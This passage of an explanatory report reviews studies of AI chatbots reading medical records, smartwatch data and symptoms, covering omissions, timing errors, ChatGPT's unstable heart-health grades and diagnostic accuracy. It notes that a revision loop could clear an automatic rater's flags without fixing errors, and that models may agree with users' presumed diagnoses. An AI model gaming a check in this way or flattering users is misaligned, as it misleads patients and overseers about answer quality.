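| Patient's conditions, drugs or allergies ignored | 15 | 4 | −73% |
| Wrong level of urgency | 4 | 3 | −25% |

The team's discussion gives an 89% reduction in grounding errors, but the counts in its own table, 57 and 23, amount to 60%.

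The 98% drop in timing errors is limited evidence of better accuracy, because the automatic rater that triggered the revisions also scored them. The critic changed answers in response to the rater's flags, so the results mainly show that it could reduce the number of flags. If the rater missed an error, the critic never revised it, and the answer counted as correct both before and after. The critic could also clear a flag without helping the patient, for example by deleting a wrong date instead of correcting it. The team reports no clinicians' ratings of the revised answers.

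The clinicians and the automatic rater also differed on when parts of the rubric applied. Clinicians marked the axis on abnormal readings as irrelevant to about 60% of the questions, while the automatic rater marked it as irrelevant to only 21%. In a stronger test, clinicians would compare original and revised answers without knowing which was which.

Still, the team presents the loop as evidence that software can find and fix these errors, not as a finished safeguard, which seems reasonable. Even by the rater's count, 23 of the 57 ungrounded answers remained ungrounded. Timing errors may be among the easier ones to fix, since the right dates are often somewhere in the notes.

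### Long records and scattered facts

LLMs are already good at looking up single facts. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, correctly answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions about patients' records. In 38 cases, though, it answered a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another with the same meaning.

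Accuracy falls when the model has to find the relevant facts in a long record. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 multiple-choice questions based on the records of 976 pregnant patients at one hospital in China. Models received either only the facts needed to answer or the patient's whole record up to the time of the question, which averaged 479 lab tests and 25 clinical notes. Gemini 3 Flash answered 79.1% of the questions correctly with only the necessary facts and 68.7% with the whole record.

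All 17 models did worse when given the whole record, and their accuracy fell as the record got longer. Limiting the input to records from the same day did not help most models, because important facts were often in records from earlier visits. Systems that first identified the information needed and then searched for it did best.

Xiang and colleagues also found that if a model got one decision wrong for a patient, it was usually more likely to get a later decision wrong for the same patient. An average accuracy of 69% could therefore hide a group of patients who repeatedly get bad answers.

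Combining facts from several hospital stays is harder still. For *MedLoCoMo* (2026), researchers used an AI model to turn the hospital records of 100 patients into long conversations between doctor and patient. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about a single stay but only 39.9% of those that required information from several stays, such as how a condition had progressed. These conversations are wordier than real records but tidier in some ways, so scores on a patient's own chart may differ.

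The same test includes questions that the patient's history cannot answer, like the one about the missing mammogram. GPT-5.1 correctly declined to answer 90% of them. Several smaller models declined almost none, even though they were built for medicine.

Models also leave out relevant facts. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to the hospital. The records came from 68 Stanford patients, with a median of 400 notes each. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, including 78% of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of responses from various models, 99.2% of the stated facts matched the record. Leaving out facts was therefore a much bigger problem than inventing them, as in Artificial Analysis's tests.

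Some of the missing 22% reflects different judgments about what an answer should include. Cahoon and colleagues found that comparing a model with a single reference answer underestimates its ability. But patients have no reference answer, so when a reply is true but incomplete, they can't tell from the reply alone that a fact is missing.

Omissions seemed less common than timing errors in Google's study, but raters could easily have missed some because the rubric didn't list the facts each answer should contain.

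A chatbot that fetches only part of a record can do as well as one that reads much more, provided it fetches the right part. Cahoon and colleagues also tried software that first selected the passages closest in meaning to the question. On average, the models then found at least as many of the relevant facts while reading 69% less text.

Doctors' questions also differ from patients' questions. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025) pairs real hospital records with questions that people posted publicly on health forums. For each question, clinicians wrote what they thought the person wanted to know. A patient's chatbot has to work that out itself before it can search the record.

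### Errors already in the record

Sometimes the record itself is wrong. *Prevalence and types of errors in the electronic health record* defines an error as the inclusion of incorrect information, such as an allergy the patient doesn't have, or the omission of relevant information, such as a serious allergic reaction. The definition excludes accurate records of a doctor's mistaken judgment.

Many patients who read their records find errors, though estimates vary widely. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* covers 6,157 people in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden, of whom 48% reported errors and 35% omissions. In a study of 8,648 adult patients and parents, cited in *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, 17% reported errors. What counts as an error is partly subjective, and some of the reported errors are only typing or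 spelling mistakes.

Other errors could affect care. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* examines 1,655 comments that patients added to their own records. About 36% concerned errors, missing information or disagreements, including one that read, "It's the left foot, not the right". An error may remain uncorrected even after someone finds it. In the study of patients and parents, only 56% of the parents who found an error in their child's record reported it to the provider.

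AI now introduces errors into medical records too. Many doctors use software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 18% of 356 drafts had accidental omissions and 11.5% contained invented information. Few of these errors were serious, but about 2.5% of the drafts contained invented information that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Doctors are supposed to correct the drafts, so the final notes should contain fewer errors.

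Errors that remain in a note can spread when another model reads it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks many times whether a cancer has returned. The doctor mentions recurrence in the note only because of these questions, and writes that it is unlikely. An AI model may take this to mean that the doctor is seriously considering a recurrence.

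To test how often such misreadings carry over into later summaries, the researchers took hospital records from before AI notes were in use and had a model insert a possible diagnosis that the original record did not contain. In the main test, a second model then summarized the patient's hospital stay. It repeated the inserted diagnosis in about 25% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16% when it rarely does. The summaries almost always presented it as a possibility rather than a fact. Standard quality scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the inserted diagnosis.

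The experiment was artificial, and some of the insertions were reasonable. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that the record did not support the inserted diagnosis in 14 of them. Seven of those 14 diagnoses reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or changes in care. Liu and colleagues did not test chatbots for patients, but those chatbots read the same kinds of notes. A disease listed as possible may also alarm a patient more than a doctor.

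Software can find some errors in a record by comparing its parts. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) introduces a test in which models look for contradictions between doctors' notes and the record's structured tables. This approach misses an error when all the parts agree, as they do for the woman who stopped taking her statin, so a chatbot has to ask her to find out that she stopped.

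## Reading data from watches and other devices

A cholesterol result in a medical record comes from a laboratory that follows shared standards. Data from a watch are a mix of measurements, estimates and scores the manufacturer designed. A chatbot can receive all of them as numbers with dates, and if it gives them equal weight, it can alarm a healthy person or reassure a sick one.

### Measurements, estimates and scores

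A watch measures heart rate by shining green light into the wrist and detecting each pulse of blood. The wearer can check the result by taking their pulse with a finger and a clock.

VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise, is a standard measure of fitness. Measuring it directly requires a treadmill and a mask, so a watch estimates it from the wearer's heart rate, movement, and details such as age and weight.

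The readiness score that Apple (2026) announced in September combines recent activity, vital signs and a sleep score, which is itself calculated with a formula, into a number from 0 to 10, with advice that ranges from "Recover" to "Go For It". A readiness score does not correspond to any single quantity in the body, and there is no outside standard that could show that a 6 should have been an 8.

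In published tests, wearables measure heart rate more accurately than quantities they have to infer, such as calories burned. In *Accuracy in Wrist-Worn, Sensor-Based Measurements of Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure in a Diverse Cohort* (2017), Shcherbina, Mattsson and colleagues tested seven wrist devices on 60 people. Six of the seven had a typical heart rate error below 5%, but the most accurate device for calories burned was still off by about 27%. Newer devices should be more accurate. Apple says its latest watches measured heart rate more accurately than other leading wearables in its own study of more than 1,000 people, but its announcement gives no error figure.

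In *Accuracy of Three Commercial Wearable Devices for Sleep Tracking in Healthy Adults* (2024), Robbins, Weaver and colleagues compared an Oura ring, a Fitbit and an Apple Watch with laboratory sleep recordings of 35 healthy adults. All three devices detected at least 95% of the time people spent asleep. They were much less reliable at identifying sleep stages, correctly classifying between 50% and 86% of the time spent in a given stage.

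VO2 max estimates can be further off. *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (Lambe and colleagues, 2025) compared the watch with a laboratory test in 30 people. On average, the watch underestimated VO2 max by about 6 units (milliliters of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute). Individual errors ranged from roughly 6 units too high to 18 too low. Many middle-aged adults have a true value in the 30s, so an underestimate of 18 units could make a fit person look very unfit.

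### The Washington Post test

In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, gave ChatGPT Health ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. KFF Health News' *Viewpoints* dates his column to 26 January, when only a small group could use the tool. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the column, under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

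Fowler asked ChatGPT for recommendations and red flags. It pointed to a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate and praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F. When he questioned this, ChatGPT called the grades a "blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data" and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. After he connected them, it raised his cardiovascular health grade to a D.

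He then repeated the question several times, and the grade ranged from an F to a B. Given the same task, Claude first gave him a C, then grades between a C and a B−. Across conversations, ChatGPT also lost track of his age, his sex and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left out blood tests it had access to.

Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F and considered Fowler's risk of a heart attack so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove it. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who studies AI in medicine, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless" and the variation "totally unacceptable". He warned that such answers could frighten healthy people and falsely reassure sick ones.

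OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. OpenAI also said it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' answers inherently vary. Both companies said their tools don't replace doctors or provide diagnoses.

The swings in the grades are the most convincing part of the test, because the same data cannot justify both an F and a B, whatever the true state of Fowler's heart. The evidence that the low grades were wrong is good but less direct, because it rests on two doctors' judgments. Fowler's doctor did order another blood test, which included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that neither chatbot had suggested checking. The column does not include the results.

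The question was also part of the problem, because medicine has no agreed letter grade for heart health and the model had to make up its own scale each time. Fowler argues that the chatbots should therefore have declined to answer, as they did when he asked at what age he might die. He got better results from narrower requests, such as asking them to plot his data or describe how his activity had changed after he had children.

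This was one man's data in an early version of the product, so it can't show how often users get answers like these. OpenAI opened the tool to the wider US public in July but didn't say in its announcement whether repeated answers had become more consistent.

In a later study, *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared their own small model with a system they call GPT Health, apparently OpenAI's health tool. Each wrote guidance for 30 people from their Fitbit sleep records. Physicians and medical students, who could see the records, rated GPT Health 4.08 out of 5 for data accuracy and the team's model 4.98.

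That suggests GPT Health made more mistakes about the data, but the team supplied the raters and trained the winning model for this task. GPT Health received a prepared summary in a single prompt, so the test did not cover how it reads data from a connected app. The test also did not repeat Fowler's question about the heart.

### Weak estimates and new watches

Two technical faults help explain Fowler's low grades. ChatGPT had his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, which doctors use to judge the risk of heart disease, but it based much of its negative assessment on the watch's VO2 max estimate. Claude also relied on the estimate and graded that measure a D+. The column notes that independent researchers have found these estimates to be about 13% too low on average. A man whose true VO2 max was 40 would appear to have about 35, and a model that treated the lower figure as a laboratory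 result would underestimate his fitness.

ChatGPT also gave weight to heart rate variability, which Topol said should not be the main basis for such a judgment.

The other fault was that ChatGPT interpreted jumps in Fowler's resting heart rate as changes in his heart, although they happened whenever he got a new watch. The watches probably measured differently, and Apple told him that it keeps improving its measurements. Software could look for this error, because Apple Health stores which device took each reading. If a measure shifts in the week that a new watch appears and then stays at its new level, the watch is the first thing to suspect. But the chatbot can make that check only if it receives the device's name along with the readings.

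The problem will probably recur. Apple's September watches measure heart rate variability as often as every five minutes, 24 times more frequently than before, and report one version for daily recovery and another for broader health. Apple has also announced a score called Health Age, which can draw on VO2 max, resting heart rate, sleep and heart rate variability. An error in any of these can affect the score, and neither the user nor a chatbot can easily find it.

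### How models handle years of readings

Apple's new watches measure heart rate every five seconds. Someone who wore one continuously would collect about 6.3 million readings in a year, roughly as many as Fowler collected in ten years. That is far too much data for an LLM to read as text, so the software has to reduce it first.

The simplest method is to put daily totals and averages into the model's context as a table. Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*, tested this at Google with 4,000 questions that have a definite answer, such as "What was my step count yesterday?" The model answered 22% correctly when it worked from the table alone and 74% when it wrote a short program to calculate the answer.

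The team's own system, the Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA), reached 84%. PHIA repeatedly plans a step, runs code or searches the web, reads the result and decides what to do next, so it can sometimes correct a program that fails. When a user asked how to feel more awake, PHIA's code found that the user slept 7.4 hours on average, within the recommended range, but less than 7 hours on 30% of nights, which the average alone would not have shown.

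PHIA used Gemini Ultra 1.0, a model from early 2024, and today's models would probably score much higher than 22% when working from a table. Code still has an advantage because its arithmetic is exact and people can check it. The test data were also simpler than real data. They came from four synthetic users that the team generated from month-long stretches of real Fitbit records.

The team also tested PHIA on 172 open-ended questions, such as "How can I improve my fitness?" People familiar with sleep and fitness data rated 83% of its answers acceptable or better, but no health experts checked the advice. One rater said that any answer containing the user's numbers counted as personalized, which would include an F grade based on a poor VO2 max estimate.

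Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the data are inadequate, and models often fail to check for that. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Google system with one agent that analyzes the data, one that supplies medical knowledge and one that coaches the user. The data agent writes a plan before it writes any code. An automatic rater scored the plans partly on whether they checked that enough data were available. The agent scored 66.5% on that point, compared with 5.3% for the underlying Gemini model without the agent's structure.

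This check matters for people like the man in the earlier example who takes off his watch whenever he feels ill. Even the agent's plans were often inadequate in this respect, and the researchers had already screened the volunteers for long gaps in their data and unreliable wear.

The agent's code passed 75.5% of the experts' tests on the first try, compared with 58.4% for the model alone. After up to five rounds of correction, the agent's score rose to 79%. Five clinicians reviewed health summaries from the medical knowledge agent, which combined 30 people's watch data, blood tests and other information. They judged that 83% of the summaries had no or minimal potential for harm, 15% had mild potential and 2% had moderate to severe potential. The full system took more than three minutes per reply on average, which may be too slow for an ordinary chat.

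Another problem is choosing which measures to include, because too few can leave out information the model needs and too many can distract it. *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data* (Lu, Abbasian and Rahmani, 2026) describes software that chooses measures using a map of how sleep, stress, activity and other measures relate to one another, both in general and for the particular user. If the user asks an open question, such as why they feel stressed, the software adds related measures that have recently been unusual. For a yes-or-no question, it favors measures that have stayed normal.

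In tests with more than 10,000 questions based on data from 40 people, AI and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from simpler methods about 70% of the time. This shows that selection improves answers, but the preference rate doesn't measure how many were correct.

### Models trained on expert advice and sensor data

Developers can also train the model itself. In *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model*, Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues (2024) adapted Gemini to give advice on sleep and fitness. They built 857 case studies, each using up to about a month of a real user's data. For most cases, Gemini drafted the advice and experts corrected it, but experts wrote the advice from scratch for 100 cases reserved for the final test.

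On the fitness cases, the adapted model, PH-LLM, and Gemini without the extra training both did about as well as the experts. On the sleep cases, the training improved the model's use of medical knowledge and personal data, but the experts' answers were still better. PH-LLM also scored 79% on 629 sleep medicine exam questions and 88% on 99 fitness questions, above the average for a sample of human experts. Those exams contain no watch data, so they don't test whether the model would notice that a watch's estimate was wrong or that the user had changed devices.

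The team also asked PH-LLM to predict how people would describe their own sleep, using sensor data from a study of 4,759 people. It matched specialized prediction models only when it received the sensor data in a special numerical encoding, not as text alone. This suggests that turning readings into words and tables loses useful information.

Google also built SensorFM, a model of sensor data rather than language. Researchers hid parts of the sensor data from five million people and trained the model to fill them in, which requires no diagnoses or other labels. Smaller models then use its learned patterns to predict specific facts about a person, such as whether they have high blood pressure.

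In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested SensorFM on 35 such tasks with data from 13,985 people. SensorFM beat conventional models built on hand-picked features in 34 of them. In a separate comparison, it beat models that used only demographic facts in 24 of 30 tasks. For the other six, months of sensor data would have added little to facts such as a person's age.

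The team then gave SensorFM's predictions to an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote health summaries for 31 real people. The agent wrote each summary three times: with ordinary watch data alone, with SensorFM's predictions added, and with the person's actual conditions and test results added. Four clinicians, who did not know which version they were reading, scored each summary on five qualities, including relevance and potential harm, for a total of 1,860 ratings.

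The clinicians rated the summaries with predictions clearly higher than those with watch data alone, and about the same as those with the true information. A summary based on a wrong prediction can be just as clear and relevant as one based on a correct prediction, so these ratings don't show that the predictions were nearly always right. The predictions are estimates, and a chatbot that presents one as a fact repeats the VO2 max mistake. Narayanswamy and colleagues intend them for screening and tracking, not to replace diagnosis.

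SensorFM was trained only on Fitbit and Pixel Watch data, and the team cautions that it may not work as well on other devices. It also uses one-minute summaries, which lose the variation from one heartbeat to the next.

These are Google's research systems, so their scores are weak evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude handles a user's watch data. OpenAI told Fowler that ChatGPT Health has custom code to organize and interpret health data. Anthropic said it had no separate version of Claude tuned for health.

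### What an alert means

A watch can also warn its wearer of a possible illness, and a chatbot may have to explain how likely the warning is to be right. That depends on the device's accuracy and on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among people like the wearer.

Suppose 1% of people have a condition. A watch alerts 95% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and gives no alert to 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 10,000 wearers, 100 have the condition, and 95 of them get an alert. Of the 9,900 without it, 5%, or 495, also get one. Only 95 of the 590 alerts, about 16%, are correct.

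The chance that an alert is right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)), where *p* is the base rate of the condition, *s* is the watch's sensitivity and *c* is its specificity. Because the base rate differs between groups, an alert from the same watch is much more likely to be right in some groups than in others.

| Base rate | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
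| 30% | 89% |

If a chatbot read "95% accurate" and told every user that an alert was probably right, it would mislead most of the people in the first two rows of the table.

Real alerts for irregular heart rhythms do better than those in the 1% example. In *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (2019), Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues followed 419,297 Apple Watch users to test alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The watch alerted 2,161 people (0.5%), a low number because it sent an alert only after finding an irregular pulse in several separate readings. With a specificity of 95%, about 21,000 people would have received false alerts.

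After an alert, the researchers sent people a patch that records the heart's electrical activity, and 450 people returned one with usable data. The patch found atrial fibrillation in 34% of them. The other alerts may still have been correct, since the condition often comes and goes and people wore the patch some time after the alert. When the watch detected another irregular rhythm while a person was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time.

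But the 84% comes from people who had already had one alert, and atrial fibrillation was much more common among them than among watch users in general. It therefore doesn't measure the chance that a first alert is right, which remains uncertain because most people who got an alert never returned a patch. *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz and colleagues, 2022), a similar study of 455,699 Fitbit users, reported nearly the same pattern. The patch found atrial fibrillation in 32% of those who wore it after an alert, and confirmed 98% of the Fitbit detections made while people were wearing the patch.

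Alert rates also vary with age. In the Apple study, about 3% of participants aged 65 or older got an alert, compared with fewer than 0.2% of those under 40. A chatbot that loses track of a user's age, as ChatGPT did with Fowler's, can't use the right base rate.

The problem grows when a user asks a chatbot to check all their data for red flags, as Fowler did. Suppose it checks 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of looking abnormal in a healthy person. The chance that at least one looks abnormal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Most healthy users would then get a warning, even if the model read every number correctly.

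## Suggesting a diagnosis

When people ask a chatbot why they feel ill or why their watch gave a warning, it normally suggests several possible causes. Doctors call a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms a differential diagnosis.

Researchers score such a list by checking where the correct condition appears. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which it comes first, and top-5 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first five. Accuracy therefore rises as more of the same list is counted. In a clinic study of a Google chatbot, described below, the correct diagnosis came first in 56% of cases, was among the first three in 75% and was among the first seven in 90%. Every miss lowers these scores equally, whether the missing condition is a cold or a heart attack.

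AI systems already do very well on simulated cases. In October, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that Microsoft's system had diagnosed such cases more accurately than generalist physicians and chosen tests with lower estimated costs. But an article in BMJ (2026) points out that real patients' symptoms often suggest several conditions, and that some fit no known condition.

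### Subtly wrong diagnoses

A subtly wrong diagnosis is plausible and rests on true facts, but misses the condition that matters or ranks it too low. For example, a 58-year-old man might get a burning feeling in his chest when he climbs stairs. His record lists acid reflux from two years ago. The chatbot correctly tells him that reflux causes burning in the chest, that he has had it before and that it often comes back. It ranks angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, fourth on its list. But discomfort that comes on with effort is typical of angina, so a doctor would want to check his heart first.

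He would have noticed at once if the chatbot had blamed his symptoms on pregnancy, because that contradicts what he knows about himself. He would need to know how angina usually feels to catch the subtle error. The facts he can check, such as his history of reflux, are all correct, which may make him trust the conclusion more. If the chatbot had not mentioned angina, he would have had no claim about it to check.

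A test of top-5 accuracy would count this list as correct if he turned out to have angina. In the clinic study, 33 of the 98 lists included the right diagnosis but did not put it first. Many of those lists were probably harmless, since the order matters most when a serious condition is listed below a minor one. But a patient who read only the first suggestion would have seen the wrong diagnosis.

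### SymptomAI

The largest test so far with people's own symptoms is *SymptomAI* (2026), by Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google. The team ran the study through the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026 and published the results in May. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation.

The team randomly assigned participants to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. The basic chatbot stuck to health topics and listed possible diagnoses, but otherwise let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. Two others asked the questions medical students learn to ask, such as when the symptom started, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse. One of these used a fixed set of questions, while the other could skip any that didn't apply. The last two chatbots chose their own questions. One updated its list of diagnoses after every reply, and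 the other gave a list only at the end.

All four interviewing agents were more accurate than the basic one, by about 28% on average. The two that used standard medical questions had a combined top-5 accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Getting people to say more seems to have mattered more than which questions the agents asked.

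That finding is useful because people often don't know which details matter. The same problem arose in an Oxford trial with 1,298 participants, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Breda and colleagues say that all the major consumer chatbots let the user lead the conversation. The gap may be smaller with current models, since the basic agent ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old. Users can also tell a chatbot to ask questions before it suggests any cause, though the study did not test how well that works.

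The team then compared SymptomAI with clinicians on 517 conversations whose participants had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. For each conversation, two of three family physicians read the transcript, with SymptomAI's suggestions removed, and each listed five conditions without using electronic tools. The third physician ranked all three lists without knowing who had written them, and put SymptomAI's first in just over half of the cases, compared with the one-third expected by chance. This physician then saw the reported diagnosis and recorded whether each list contained it.

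SymptomAI's lists were more likely than the clinician's to contain the diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 2.56. This ratio comes from McNemar's test, which ignores cases that both got right or both got wrong. It is the number of cases that only SymptomAI got right divided by the number that only the clinician got right, so it does not mean that SymptomAI was right 2.56 times as often overall. When just one of them had the diagnosis, it was SymptomAI about 72% of the time.

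When the clinicians felt confident in their own lists, they and SymptomAI did about equally well. SymptomAI's lead came from the cases where the clinicians were unsure.

The clinicians were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they could not examine the patients or ask their own questions. Breda and colleagues think this made little difference, because SymptomAI also did better on the conversations that the clinicians judged most complete. But even those transcripts contain only answers to the questions SymptomAI asked. The result is good evidence that SymptomAI could interpret a transcript better than these three physicians, but much weaker evidence that it could diagnose patients better than a doctor who sees them.

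The study's other main weakness is that it checked accuracy against the diagnoses participants said they had received, which they typed in either right after the chat or two weeks later. Only 1,228 people, about 9%, gave a usable diagnosis. Some may have misremembered it or given an old one. The provider may also have been wrong, as the team cites an estimate that 10–15% of clinical encounters involve a diagnostic error.

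Random mistakes of this kind would mostly lower everyone's score, but other errors could favor SymptomAI. Participants saw its suggestions before they reported a diagnosis, so some may have repeated them to their doctor, or the suggestions may have influenced how they remembered what the doctor said. Some had also lived with a condition for years and may have described it with the diagnosis in mind. The team used an AI model to remove conversations with too little information for any diagnosis, so the accuracy figures apply only to the conversations that remained.

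SymptomAI suggested diagnoses without using watch data. The team later compared its diagnoses with more than 500,000 days of Fitbit data and found strong links between the data and infections such as influenza. Among 1,546 people whom SymptomAI had diagnosed with a respiratory infection, measures such as nighttime heart rate changed in the days before the chat. This suggests that many of those diagnoses were right, at least about the general type of illness. It doesn't show that a chatbot would diagnose an individual more accurately if it had watch data.

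### Google's chatbot in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) judged accuracy against a more reliable standard, but with far fewer patients. It tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which Google developed to interview patients and suggest diagnoses, at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from April to November 2025. On 8 October 2026, Google announced the study's publication in The Lancet in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

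The patients had booked an urgent care visit for a single complaint, and clinic staff had already decided they did not need emergency care. The team excluded people known to be pregnant, people with a mental health complaint, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Of the 114 people who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of those attended their appointment.

Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the complaint, summarized what the patient had said so the patient could correct it, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, could stop it, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. The team sent the transcript to the clinician who would see the patient.

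Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical chart. AMIE's first suggestion matched that diagnosis in 55 of 98 cases. A match was among its first three suggestions in 73 cases and among its first seven in 88. The team also counted suggestions that were very close to the final diagnosis as matches.

A chart review is better than a patient's memory, but this one was not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE was compared with the judgment of a clinician who may have already read its list. Clinicians who had read the transcript completed 44 surveys, and in 57% of them they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. If a clinician adopted AMIE's first suggestion and nobody tested it, that suggestion would count as correct even if it was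 wrong. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the untested cases, though the difference was not statistically significant, and it was still high in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

Other physicians rated AMIE's and the treating clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses without knowing which was which, and found them similar in quality. They rated the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and cost-effective. Neither comparison was even, because the clinicians had the patient's record, could often do a physical exam, and could read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat.

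Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats. They were to step in if there was a danger of harm to the patient or others, serious distress, possible clinical harm from the conversation, or a request from the patient to stop. This result is reassuring, but it is consistent with a true rate as high as 3%. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. None of them needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognizes an emergency.

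Supervisors sometimes stepped in without stopping the chat. In one case AMIE had described a past operation as still to come, a timing error like those Gemini made with medical records. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the Lancet version also reports that supervisors added clinical information in five chats, and that a doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because a possible cancer on the list had made the patient anxious. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. Accuracy scores don't measure harms like this patient's anxiety. Adding an unlikely but serious disease to a list can only raise its score, even though most people who read the list won't have the disease.

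Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether they got the right diagnosis sooner or more often than they would have without it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. The researchers say the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", as Hits Radio reports. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, said the study can't show how safe the approach would be without close supervision. People who ask ChatGPT or Claude about their symptoms at home don't have that supervision.

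### Fixation on the first complaint

In the Boston study, the researchers used another Gemini model to examine AMIE's working list of diagnoses after each turn of the conversation. When AMIE's final list was right, its working list was often accurate from the start and improved with more questions, but more questions did not help when the final list was wrong. AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation in both cases and was not linked to accuracy, so patients can't treat a confident answer as a sign of a correct one.

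Brodeur and colleagues compare this to premature closure, a doctor's tendency to stop looking once one explanation seems to fit. Their analysis cannot show the cause, since the cases AMIE got wrong may have been harder. To find the cause, researchers have to change the conversation and see whether the answer changes.

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and an emergency patient, and another 50 that clinicians had written. The models had to assign one of five levels of urgency at five points in each conversation. The experiment measured urgency rather than diagnosis, but a diagnosis also depends on combining early and late evidence.

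The models did about as well after the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint, as after the whole conversation. Deleting those four turns changed their performance at every later point, while deleting turns from the middle made almost no difference. When the researchers asked for warning signs, the models found them in the later turns. But the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct level a lower probability as the conversation went on.

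In 50 of the conversations, the models and three expert clinicians could wait before deciding. Most models decided in the first half of the conversation, while the clinicians tended to wait. On weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 and the best model scored 0.30. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not generally help.

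When the researchers moved the opening turns to the end, the models' final performance returned to normal. The models may therefore give too much weight to the main complaint wherever it appears, rather than simply to whatever comes first.

The complaint a patient starts with isn't always the important one. Two people had to leave the Boston study partway through their chats because they really wanted to discuss a different problem from the one they had booked the visit for. One problem was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health.

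Connecting a record might reduce fixation by giving the model other facts to consider alongside the complaint. If someone reports back pain, for example, a past cancer in the record should change the list of possible diagnoses. The models in Srirag and colleagues' experiment did better, scoring 0.59 to 0.70, when they received the complete emergency record at once. But that record described the same visit, and staff had already collected and organized the relevant facts. A personal health record mostly describes earlier visits, and a model is more likely to miss a detail in a long one, as happened with the pregnancy records from China. No published study appears to have measured fixation with and without a patient's history.

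### Agreement with the user

Patients often have a diagnosis in mind when they ask about a symptom. They may ask whether their tiredness is a thyroid problem instead of asking what could cause it, and a model that tends to agree with its user may then focus on the thyroid.

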